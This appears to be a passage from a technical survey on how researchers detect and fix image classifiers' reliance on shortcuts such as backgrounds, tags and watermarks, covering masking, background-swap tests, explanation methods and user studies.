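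LIME has this problem too, since it hides patches. Jain's team ran it on the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. Rankings from two different colours agreed barely more than random rankings would.

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a researcher who removes a region has to fill it with other pixels. A *vision transformer* (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers compare the tokens with one another and can handle any number of them, so a researcher can leave out the tokens for the unwanted region. Jain and colleagues found that a small ViT usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the prediction changed,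 the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

The ViT also did better than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of dropping tokens, although dropping tokens worked best. Blacking out pixels can still cause serious errors in a ViT. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a ViT to detect tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches of a scan, the model's answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

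Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer *c* on masked pictures, *q*(*c*), and on complete ones, *p*(*c*):

bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln(*q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*)).

Suppose a model answers "healthy" on half of the complete scans and on 90% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the proportions stay the same, but masking could still have changed the answers for equal numbers of scans in each direction.

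### What to put in the hole

Researchers have no agreed best way to erase part of a picture, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out. The main options have different problems:

| Method | What the model receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out, or another flat colour | Hard-edged shapes | The shapes can act as evidence for some other class |
| Blurring | A smeared copy of the region | Some of the feature survives |
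| Infilling | Invented but realistic content | The new content can contain clues to the label |
| Dropping patches | Fewer patches | It needs a model that accepts gaps, and it can remove part of the object at the edges |

Blurring reduced missingness bias in Jain's experiments, but the researchers could still roughly tell what a fully blurred picture showed. So if the prediction stays the same after blurring, the model may still be using the blurred feature.

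Infilling produces the most natural pictures, but the infilling model has learned correlations of its own. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues avoided it when they removed objects from photographs in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They worried that an infilling model might have learned to complete a damaged flower by putting an insect on it, restoring the object they wanted to remove. Bersch, Tran and Roig used infilling in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), but a person chose the region, repeated the process where necessary and inspected every result. Automatic infilling had often left pieces of the object behind or produced implausible structures.

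The size of the hole can also reveal the label. Xiao's team trained a network on objects against a black background, then tested it on pictures with the rectangle around the object covered. It was right about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the rectangle revealed how large the object had been. Dropping patches doesn't rule this out, since the remaining tokens keep their positions and the network could in principle infer the shape of the gap.

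Repeating the test with several fills is a sensible precaution. Bersch and colleagues put cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, and the choice of fill made little difference. The drop is therefore unlikely to be specific to black backgrounds, though the edges of the cut-outs could have contributed in all three cases.

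Another approach is to retrain the model on pictures with missing patches. Jain's team did this with the ResNet-50, removing half of the patches, and greatly reduced the bias. But retraining produces a different network, which may not rely on the same features as the one under investigation. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and replace its output scores *z* with *Wz* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that a masked picture tends to get the same answer as the complete one. With two classes, this correction requires only six numbers, and it worked about as well as retraining or better. However, because it is fitted to keep answers the same, it could hide some of the real effect of removing a feature when testing for shortcuts.

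### Inserting the feature

An insertion test adds the suspected shortcut to pictures that lack it. For example, Lapuschkin's team pasted the source tag from the horse pictures onto a picture of a Ferrari. Adebayo and colleagues used the same idea to build a measurement over a whole test set.

They began by building faulty models on purpose. One task was to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and in one version of the training data they pasted a hospital's initials onto every X-ray from the pre-puberty group. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut. To check that a model had really learned the shortcut, they calculated its *spurious score*:

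score = P(model answers *j* after insertion | model did not answer *j* before),

where *j* is the class that the shortcut went with in training. Imagine 200 X-rays without the tag, 40 of which the model assigns to the pre-puberty group. Those 40 cannot move into the group, so the score leaves them out. If adding the tag moves 144 of the other 160 into it, the score is 144/160 = 0.9.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. These limits suited their purpose of comparing explanations from models that clearly used a shortcut with explanations from models that clearly didn't. A model whose highest score was 0.3 would be neither, but that score might matter a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

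The score counts only changes of answer, so it can miss weaker effects. If the tag raised the probability of "pre-puberty" from 5% to 45% on every X-ray, but another class remained more probable, the score would be zero. Recording the change in probability as well would reveal such effects. Even a high score doesn't show which property of the tag the model is responding to, since any bright mark in the corner might do the same. Pasting a different hospital's initials in the same place, at the same size, would help to test this.

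### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are hard to remove or insert cleanly, because every photograph has one. It is more natural to replace one background with another. Xiao's team built a set of test pictures for this purpose called ImageNet-9. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, with 450 test pictures per class. They then cut out the objects and made two new versions of the test set:

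- In Mixed-Same, each object appears on a background from another picture of the same class.
- In Mixed-Rand, each object appears on a background from a randomly chosen class.

The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same isolates the effect of backgrounds better than comparing it with the original photographs, because cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy by leaving rough edges and traces of the old background around the object. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 96.2% of the originals right, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points were already lost in Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the right class. The background gap is the remaining 6.0 points.

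Some of those 13.9 points may still come from the background. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so Mixed-Same can place a flamingo on a forest background taken from a woodpecker image. The gap therefore probably understates how much a model depends on the right scene.

In 2020 the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine broad classes. For ResNet-50, the two figures were 6.0 and 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's finer class labels nor its larger number of pictures explained much of the difference between the two kinds of training. Training on randomised backgrounds nearly closed the gap.

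An average over random backgrounds can hide much worse cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao's team found at least one background that made the model predict the background's class. One insect background did this to about half of the non-insect objects. The team also reported that models needed the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly, meaning they got the original right but the Mixed-Rand version wrong. This figure has no Mixed-Same control, so damage from cutting and pasting presumably accounts for part of it.

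### A worked example with a control

The same kind of control works for any swap. The following numbers are invented. A developer tests two bird classifiers on 1,000 photographs, then cuts out the birds and pastes each one onto two new backgrounds:

| Version of the 1,000 pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 95% | 95% |
| Different background of the same type (land for land, water for water) | 93% | 75% |
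| Background of the other type | 73% | 73% |

Both models lose 22 points between the top row and the bottom row, so without the middle row they would look equally dependent on the background. In the middle row, where the background is edited but its type stays the same, Model A loses only 2 points. It loses another 20 when the type changes, so it does rely on the background. Model B loses 20 points from the editing and only 2 more from the change of type, so adding training data with swapped backgrounds would target the wrong fault.

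Model B's 2-point difference might even be due to chance. The comparison uses the same birds twice, so the difference depends only on birds that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Suppose the model gets 60 birds right only on the same type of background and 40 right only on the other type. The difference is 20 of the 1,000 birds, or 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 1 point. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points.

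The control works only if the editing is equally bad in both versions. A fringe of green leaves around a woodpecker may blend into another forest but stand out against a lake. The fringe would then lower accuracy only in the bottom row, and the developer would mistake the drop for an effect of the background.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared background swaps on Waterbirds with swaps to another background of the same type. They made four composites of each bird and calculated uncertainty by bird rather than by picture, since pictures of the same bird are not independent evidence. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the two ImageNet-9 sets picture by picture, so that the object has the same pixels, size and position in both. It then repeats the comparison with a neutral background to check that the result doesn't depend on one particular replacement.

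### How much do current models rely on backgrounds?

Much of the recent evidence concerns CLIP and similar models, which learn to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and choosing the closest. Its training data are far more varied than ImageNet, so it might depend less on backgrounds.

The gap is still there on ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training such a model, using the same network design and pictures, with a simple classifier added on top. The gap was similar for all three, at 12.1 points for CLIP's training objective, 11.1 for the closely related SigLIP objective, and 11.3 for the paper's new method. These are fairly small research models, and the added classifier was trained on ImageNet-9 itself, so the figures are more comparable to the 13 to 22 points from 2020 than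 to the 6 to 14. They suggest a modest improvement at most, and they don't show how the largest commercial models would do.

Other researchers have tried to measure the effect with unedited photographs. The CounterAnimals benchmark divides animal pictures into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (*Concept Regions Matter*, 2025) found that a CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. But they attributed nearly the same share of errors to the background in both, 6.2% and 7.3%. The sets also differ in pose and viewpoint, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about backgrounds.

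They therefore used an image-editing model to make 33,000 controlled variants, placing objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. The CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. *Concept Regions Matter* tested other CLIP models and found mostly the same classes to be sensitive, though accuracy on one class fell by about 20% in one model and 80% in another. These figures compare edited pictures with originals and have no same-class control, so they probably overstate the effect of the background.

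To investigate what caused the model's errors, Agarwal and colleagues blocked its attention to one group of similar patches at a time. Like dropping tokens, this avoids introducing black pixels. They measured how much each group supported the wrong answer and checked whether the important groups lay on the object or the background. Across 18 models, the background caused 14% to 36% of errors on the new scenes, and 28% to 51% when the researchers made the object smaller.

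More often, the models confused two similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, based on evidence from the animal itself. But a new background can change a close decision between two apes even when most of the evidence comes from the ape, so the shares above may miss some background effects. Larger models were more accurate but did not reliably have a smaller share of background errors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches. In one pair of models, the one with smaller patches had a much lower share of background errors (14.2% against 23.6%), but in OpenAI's original pair, the model with larger patches had a slightly lower share on these scenes (14.0% against 15.6%).

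The background can matter even more when the label describes an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that showed a person doing one action in a setting typical of another. CLIP predicted the person's action 4.32% of the time and the action that matched the background 15.07% of the time. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos. The test somewhat favours the background because a single frame shows no movement, which makes the person's action hard to recognise.

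All these tests treat a background as either fitting or not. Bersch and colleagues instead measured what happens as the fit gets gradually worse. They needed a scale of how different two classes are, and they took it from image classifiers. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the classifier have weights that point in similar directions. For classes *i* and *j* with weights *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is

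*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ).

They averaged this over ten classifiers, then ranked every class by its distance from the original object in each scene. They pasted objects from across the ranking into 260 scenes, made about 954,000 pictures, and tested 35 models.

Accuracy fell steadily in every model, including CLIP, as the distance grew. The fall from the best-fitting to the worst-fitting objects was between 9 and 19 points, averaging 14.5. Every picture in this comparison is a composite, so cutting and pasting reduces accuracy at every distance.

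Some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, which could have distorted the trend. When Bersch's team allowed for the position and size of the objects and for the average difficulty of each cut-out and scene, the fall shrank to 9.9 points. To address the problem of the green fringe, they also measured the jumps in colour and brightness around the pasted objects in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, and allowing for these jumps hardly changed the result.

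The steady decline in accuracy is an average over scenes. In 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in scenes such as rooms and streets than in natural ones. The researchers don't know why. The result also depends on how one measures distance. With a scale based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. A scale taken from classifiers could be circular, since it comes from the same kind of model as those under test, but circularity doesn't seem to explain the decline. Accuracy still fell by 12.0 points on a scale built from three other networks that had learned their visual features without ImageNet labels.

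A background can also affect a model without changing its answer. Sahoo and colleagues studied CLIP and SigLIP models that could decline to answer when unsure. The researchers measured confidence by the *margin*, the difference between the two highest class scores, and their paired swaps showed that changing the background changes the margin. When three models answered about 80% of the Waterbirds test pictures, the answer rate for the group they answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. A test that counted only changed answers would miss this effect, but recording the scores as well can reveal it.

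## Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

To use any of the interventions described so far, a developer must already suspect a particular feature, such as the background of an image or a hospital's initials on an X-ray. A developer who hasn't thought of the right feature needs an explanation method to suggest it. This sometimes works. For example, SpRAy's groups of heatmaps revealed that a network was using padding to recognise aeroplanes. It is harder to say how often it works, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find but can't count the ones they miss.

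### Asking people what the neurons respond to

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for shortcuts in ImageNet without a list of suspects. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because single neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. For each class, they ranked the neurons by

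importance = average activation on pictures that the network assigns to the class × weight of the neuron's connection to the class,

and kept the top five.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the five pictures that activated each neuron most, along with heatmaps of where the neuron responded and copies of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture made it clear that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose something other than the main object, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious.

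The study examined five neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in total. Workers judged 160 of these features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five were spurious. These figures don't estimate how common shortcuts are in ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers chose classes that were especially easy or hard for models. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons, so examining more neurons per class would probably have revealed more.

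The labels describe neurons in one unusual network, and an ordinary network might not use the same features. To check, Singla and Feizi took, for each neuron, the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most and added random noise to the area where it responded. They chose noise over black patches because it leaves the content visible. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

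This is good evidence that explanations can reveal shortcuts nobody had named. However, workers had to be able to see and recognise each feature. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss signals with no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race.

### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. As was usual, their first dataset combined positive and negative X-rays from different sources: 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Anything that differed between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.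 In the second, the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive X-ray higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They tested each model on new X-rays from its own sources and then on the other dataset. AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for one model and from 0.992 to 0.76 for the other, so the models lost about 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

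Heatmaps then suggested what the models were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

The team also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. The network changed how opaque the lungs appeared, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the letters and image borders too. The classifiers reliably gave the generated X-rays the opposite diagnosis. The changes together were therefore enough to switch the diagnosis, but this result doesn't show which of them mattered, because the generative network had learned how the two sets of X-rays differed, not how the classifiers worked.

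To test the letters on their own, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more. The positive X-ray's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a larger drop than any random patch caused, although the probability was still almost 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised the output, but only to a probability of about 1%. These are large effects in a few X-rays, and they don't show how many diagnoses depended on each cue.

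The explanations only partly revealed a fault that nobody suspected. DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to suspect the way other teams had combined their data, and the drop in performance on the other dataset confirmed that something was wrong. The heatmaps showed them where to look. This was still valuable, because an outside test can miss a shortcut that also works on the outside data. For example, the team found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so a classifier that used sex as a shortcut might do well there too.

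Another way to check such data is to start from a list of possible shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one property of an X-ray, and tests whether that property separates the positive cases from the negative ones. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A heatmap could easily miss such differences because they affect the whole image.

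### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In cases like these, nobody knows for certain what the model uses, so it's hard to say whether a heatmap is right. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 study by planting the tag, stripes or blurred background themselves, in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs as well as in the hand X-rays. They then compared explanations from models that used the shortcut (the faulty models) and models that didn't (the normal ones) in three ways:

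- The *known-signal measure* compares the faulty model's heatmap for a picture that contains the shortcut with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high value means that the method finds a shortcut when the user has the right pictures to look at.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the faulty and normal models' maps for pictures without the shortcut. This represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and has no examples of it. If the maps look alike, the user has no reason to worry.
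- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps for pictures that contain the shortcut. If they look alike, the map may suggest that a normal model is faulty. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

For heatmaps, all of these use structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. With the tag as the shortcut, two of the four methods they tested gave these results:

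| Maps compared | Hands, plain gradient | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, plain gradient | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Faulty and normal model, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and normal model, tag present | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Normal model and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

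The top row shows that heatmaps find a visible tag, but the bottom row shows that they also highlight it in models that ignore it. For the dogs, the normal model's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's was (0.76 against 0.71). A bright patch over the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. All four methods had limited success in showing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew the model relied on it.

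The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut, yet 0.37 is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' maps looked quite different. Two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the difference would warn anyone of a fault.

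The researchers also tested TCAV, which scores concepts that the user names, and influence functions, which rank training examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it did not detect the blur. When the researchers tested only other concepts, such as clinical features, the scores of the faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. Influence functions ranked more training pictures with the shortcut near the top for faulty models than for normal ones, but only when the researchers started from a test picture that contained the shortcut.

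### What people do with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose some of them to be told about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw explanations, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

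| Model and instructions | Predictions only | SmoothGrad heatmaps | TCAV | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, not told | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Faulty, not told | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Normal, told | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, told | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

No group that was unaware of the shortcut conclusively rejected the faulty model. Among the groups that knew about it, only the TCAV group did. Explanations had some effect on unsuspecting participants, whose median rating of the faulty model was 3 rather than 4. But a 3 would not stop a company from using the model, and people who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3.

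These results are much less encouraging than those of the husky and wolf experiment, in which nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. But the two studies measured different things, and a participant might notice a tag and still recommend the model.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, suggests another reason why people let a shortcut pass. The researchers gave models several kinds of fault and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap (plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients), and rated the models on the same five-point scale.

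To study a shortcut, the researchers put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images got 97% accuracy on backgrounds with no animal in them. All 15 heatmap methods tested put weight on the background, and their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to one version of the ideal map. For some methods, the score depended heavily on which ideal map was used. VarGrad scored 0.98 against a map based on its own output for the empty background, but 0.075 against a map that marked the whole background evenly.

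Most participants who rated the shortcut model noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. Even so, their median ratings were 2 for plain gradients, 2 for SmoothGrad and 3 for Integrated Gradients, and some people recommended the model. A model with no fault also got a 3 with Integrated Gradients.

Participants were much firmer about the other faults, but mostly because of the predictions:

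- *Wrong labels.* The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. Heatmaps for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as those from a model trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Participants rejected the model, with median ratings of 1 or 2, because its answers were wrong.
- *Reset weights.* When the researchers repeated the weight randomisation from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Guided Backpropagation failed again, along with several related methods. Participants again rejected the model because of its labels.
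- *Unfamiliar pictures.* A network trained on photographs can produce a heatmap for a picture of clothing that looks like the one from a network trained on clothing, even though the two rank the pixels quite differently. When participants saw dogs of breeds that the model had not learned, the wrong labels gave it away.

Judging a model by its answers is sensible for most faults, but it can miss a shortcut, because a model that uses one is usually right on ordinary pictures. The researchers note that the task may have encouraged people to judge by answers, since they can often tell whether a dog's label is right. It's unclear what people would do with X-rays they couldn't read.

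### Do the explanations contain the information?

People may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it, or because the sign is too subtle for them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a second classifier. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train 100 models on data with a planted shortcut and 100 on clean data.
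2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model or a clean one.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*.

A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. In theory, the lowest average loss such a classifier can reach is 1 − *D* bits, where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. *D* is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy because their classifiers did not get close enough to this limit.

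Unlike the 2022 measures, a single scale makes different kinds of explanation comparable. It also reveals useless explanations. In a toy test, Cardozo's team made heatmaps of pure noise. These scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap, but their divergence score was 0.512.

On simple drawings of shapes with a planted shortcut (a square, stripe or noise pattern), heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 and influential training examples between 0.80 and 0.89. Pictures without the shortcut are closer to what an unsuspecting user would see. For such pictures from the class paired with the shortcut in training, heatmaps scored 0.84 to 0.90. For those from other classes, heatmaps scored 0.59 to 0.69 and influential examples 0.71 to 0.86.

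The explanations seem to contain information about shortcuts, and Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't see it. However, their classifier learned from 140 models with known answers about the same shortcut, which an unsuspecting user wouldn't have. It might also have picked up side effects of training on altered pictures, such as a general change in the texture of the heatmaps. The score is useful for choosing between explanation methods, but to check a new model with it, a developer would first have to know which shortcut to plant.

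### Marking the object instead of the shortcut

It is often easier to know what a model should use than to list everything it shouldn't. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, therefore start with a picture that has a box drawn around the object and treat any strong influence from outside the box as suspicious.

They drop one of the picture's 196 patches at a time and record how much the vision transformer's confidence in the right class falls. Two ratios then compare the patches outside the box with those inside:

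average index = average influence outside ÷ average influence inside

maximum index = largest influence outside ÷ largest influence inside.

A value above 1 means that the outside matters more. To see why both the average and maximum indices are useful, suppose a box covers 46 patches, each with an influence of 0.01. Of the 150 patches outside the box, one contains a watermark with an influence of 0.30 and the rest have none. The average influence outside is 0.30 ÷ 150 = 0.002, so the average index is 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2. The maximum index is 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30, which makes the watermark easy to notice.

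An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (2025), applies this to three models with the same design but different training. On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for a model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE learn their visual features without labels. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the three worst classes for every model, with values from 2.56 to 4.99. The space bar also stood out in *Salient ImageNet*, which is some reassurance that the two methods detect something real.

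Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred pictures with high values and found watermarks, as well as players that the models used to recognise a sport's ball. But some high values came from the boxes. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few plants, so a model that used the rest of the field would look faulty. Pictures of "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" are nearly identical, and the surrounding keyboard is a reasonable clue for recognising a space bar. In a small case study on mammograms, high values identified images in which the model used areas outside the breast.

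This method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, so it suits unsuspected faults better than most methods do. It does require a vision transformer, boxes or outlines for the objects, and 196 extra runs of the model per picture. It can't detect a shortcut inside the box, such as a surgical marking on a skin lesion. It may also miss a large background because it removes only one patch at a time, and a lake that fills 100 patches is still visible when one is gone.

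### Comparing the model with a balanced one

People can't see some shortcuts, wherever they are in the image. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for such cases that uses three models. In one example, the researchers check whether the test model uses the patient's sex to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. A reference model learns the same task from data in which sex and diagnosis are balanced, and a third model learns to predict sex.

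OSCAR computes heatmaps from all three models for the same test images, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region across all images gives one profile per model. If the test model uses sex, its profile should resemble that of the sex model. Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three models may find the middle of the image more useful than the corners. OSCAR therefore subtracts whatever the reference model's profile can predict and correlates the remainders:

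ρ = corr(*e*(test), *e*(sex)),

where each *e* is the part of a profile that a straight-line fit to the reference profile leaves unexplained. Each region's contribution to ρ can then be drawn as a map of where the shortcut seems to be.

Achara and colleagues planted strong shortcuts by making sex match the diagnosis in all but 50 of 10,000 training X-rays. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. For a similar link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces, it was between 0.85 and 0.97. As they added more examples that broke the link, the correlation fell to about zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

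A simple classifier could also predict the patient's sex from the internal activations of the balanced reference model almost as well as from those of the most biased one, with AUCs of 0.909 and 0.924 in one comparison on the X-rays. A model can therefore encode a feature without relying on it much, so a developer who finds the patient's sex in the activations can't yet conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut.

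OSCAR can work when the shortcut isn't visible, but somebody has to suspect the attribute, label it, and collect enough balanced data to train the reference model. With those labels, a developer could also measure the test model's accuracy for each group, so OSCAR mainly adds the shortcut's location in the image. OSCAR assumes that images are roughly aligned, as X-rays and cropped faces are, and would probably do badly on Waterbirds, where the birds appear in different places. The result is still a correlation between heatmaps, and two models could rely on the same part of the chest for different reasons.

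### Claims that could turn out to be false

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation is a reliable guide to debugging only if it makes a claim that an experiment could disprove. Drawing on earlier work by Leavitt and Morcos, they say that heatmaps often fail this requirement. For example, a bright patch in the corner of an X-ray implies no definite prediction about what will happen if the patch is covered. If the diagnosis changes, the map looks right, but if it stays the same, one can still say that the model also had other evidence.

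The test by DeGrave's team could have disproved their claim that the letters mattered in particular. Four of the 1,000 random patches affected the negative X-ray more than the letters did. If 500 had, the team would have had to give up the claim.

Lee and colleagues argue that running an experiment is not always enough. Intervening on a supposed feature may change several behaviours at once, or it may work on some inputs but not on similar ones. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. They imagine a translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who are not doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could then represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that training set can show which. The model would be inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represents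 "doctor". To find out, a researcher needs sentences about men who are not doctors, just as the waterbirds on land are needed to separate the bird from the background.

When a model's answers look right and nobody knows what to test, Lee and colleagues also ask that the method be reproducible. It should identify the same mechanism when someone repeats the analysis or changes the inputs slightly. Otherwise, the supposed fault may be noise.

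These standards are demanding for a first look at a model, and Lee and colleagues accept that heatmaps can help researchers form ideas. Lapuschkin's team, for example, first noticed the source tag in heatmaps of horse pictures, then tested its effect by cutting it out and pasting it elsewhere.

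## How does replacing backgrounds in training images work, and how well?

A developer who has shown that a model relies on backgrounds can retrain it on the same kind of edited pictures that revealed the problem. In *background swapping*, a program cuts the object out of a training picture, pastes it onto a background from another picture, and keeps the object's label. The aim is to make the background independent of the label:

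P(label, background) = P(label) × P.

It follows that P(label | background) = P(label). The background then doesn't help predict the label, so a network gains nothing by learning to use it.

### Why the backgrounds must come from every label

Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, in which 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. Different ways of swapping give these shares of pictures:

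| | No swapping | Swapped within each label | Swapped across all labels | Always taken from the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a picture with water shows a waterbird | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

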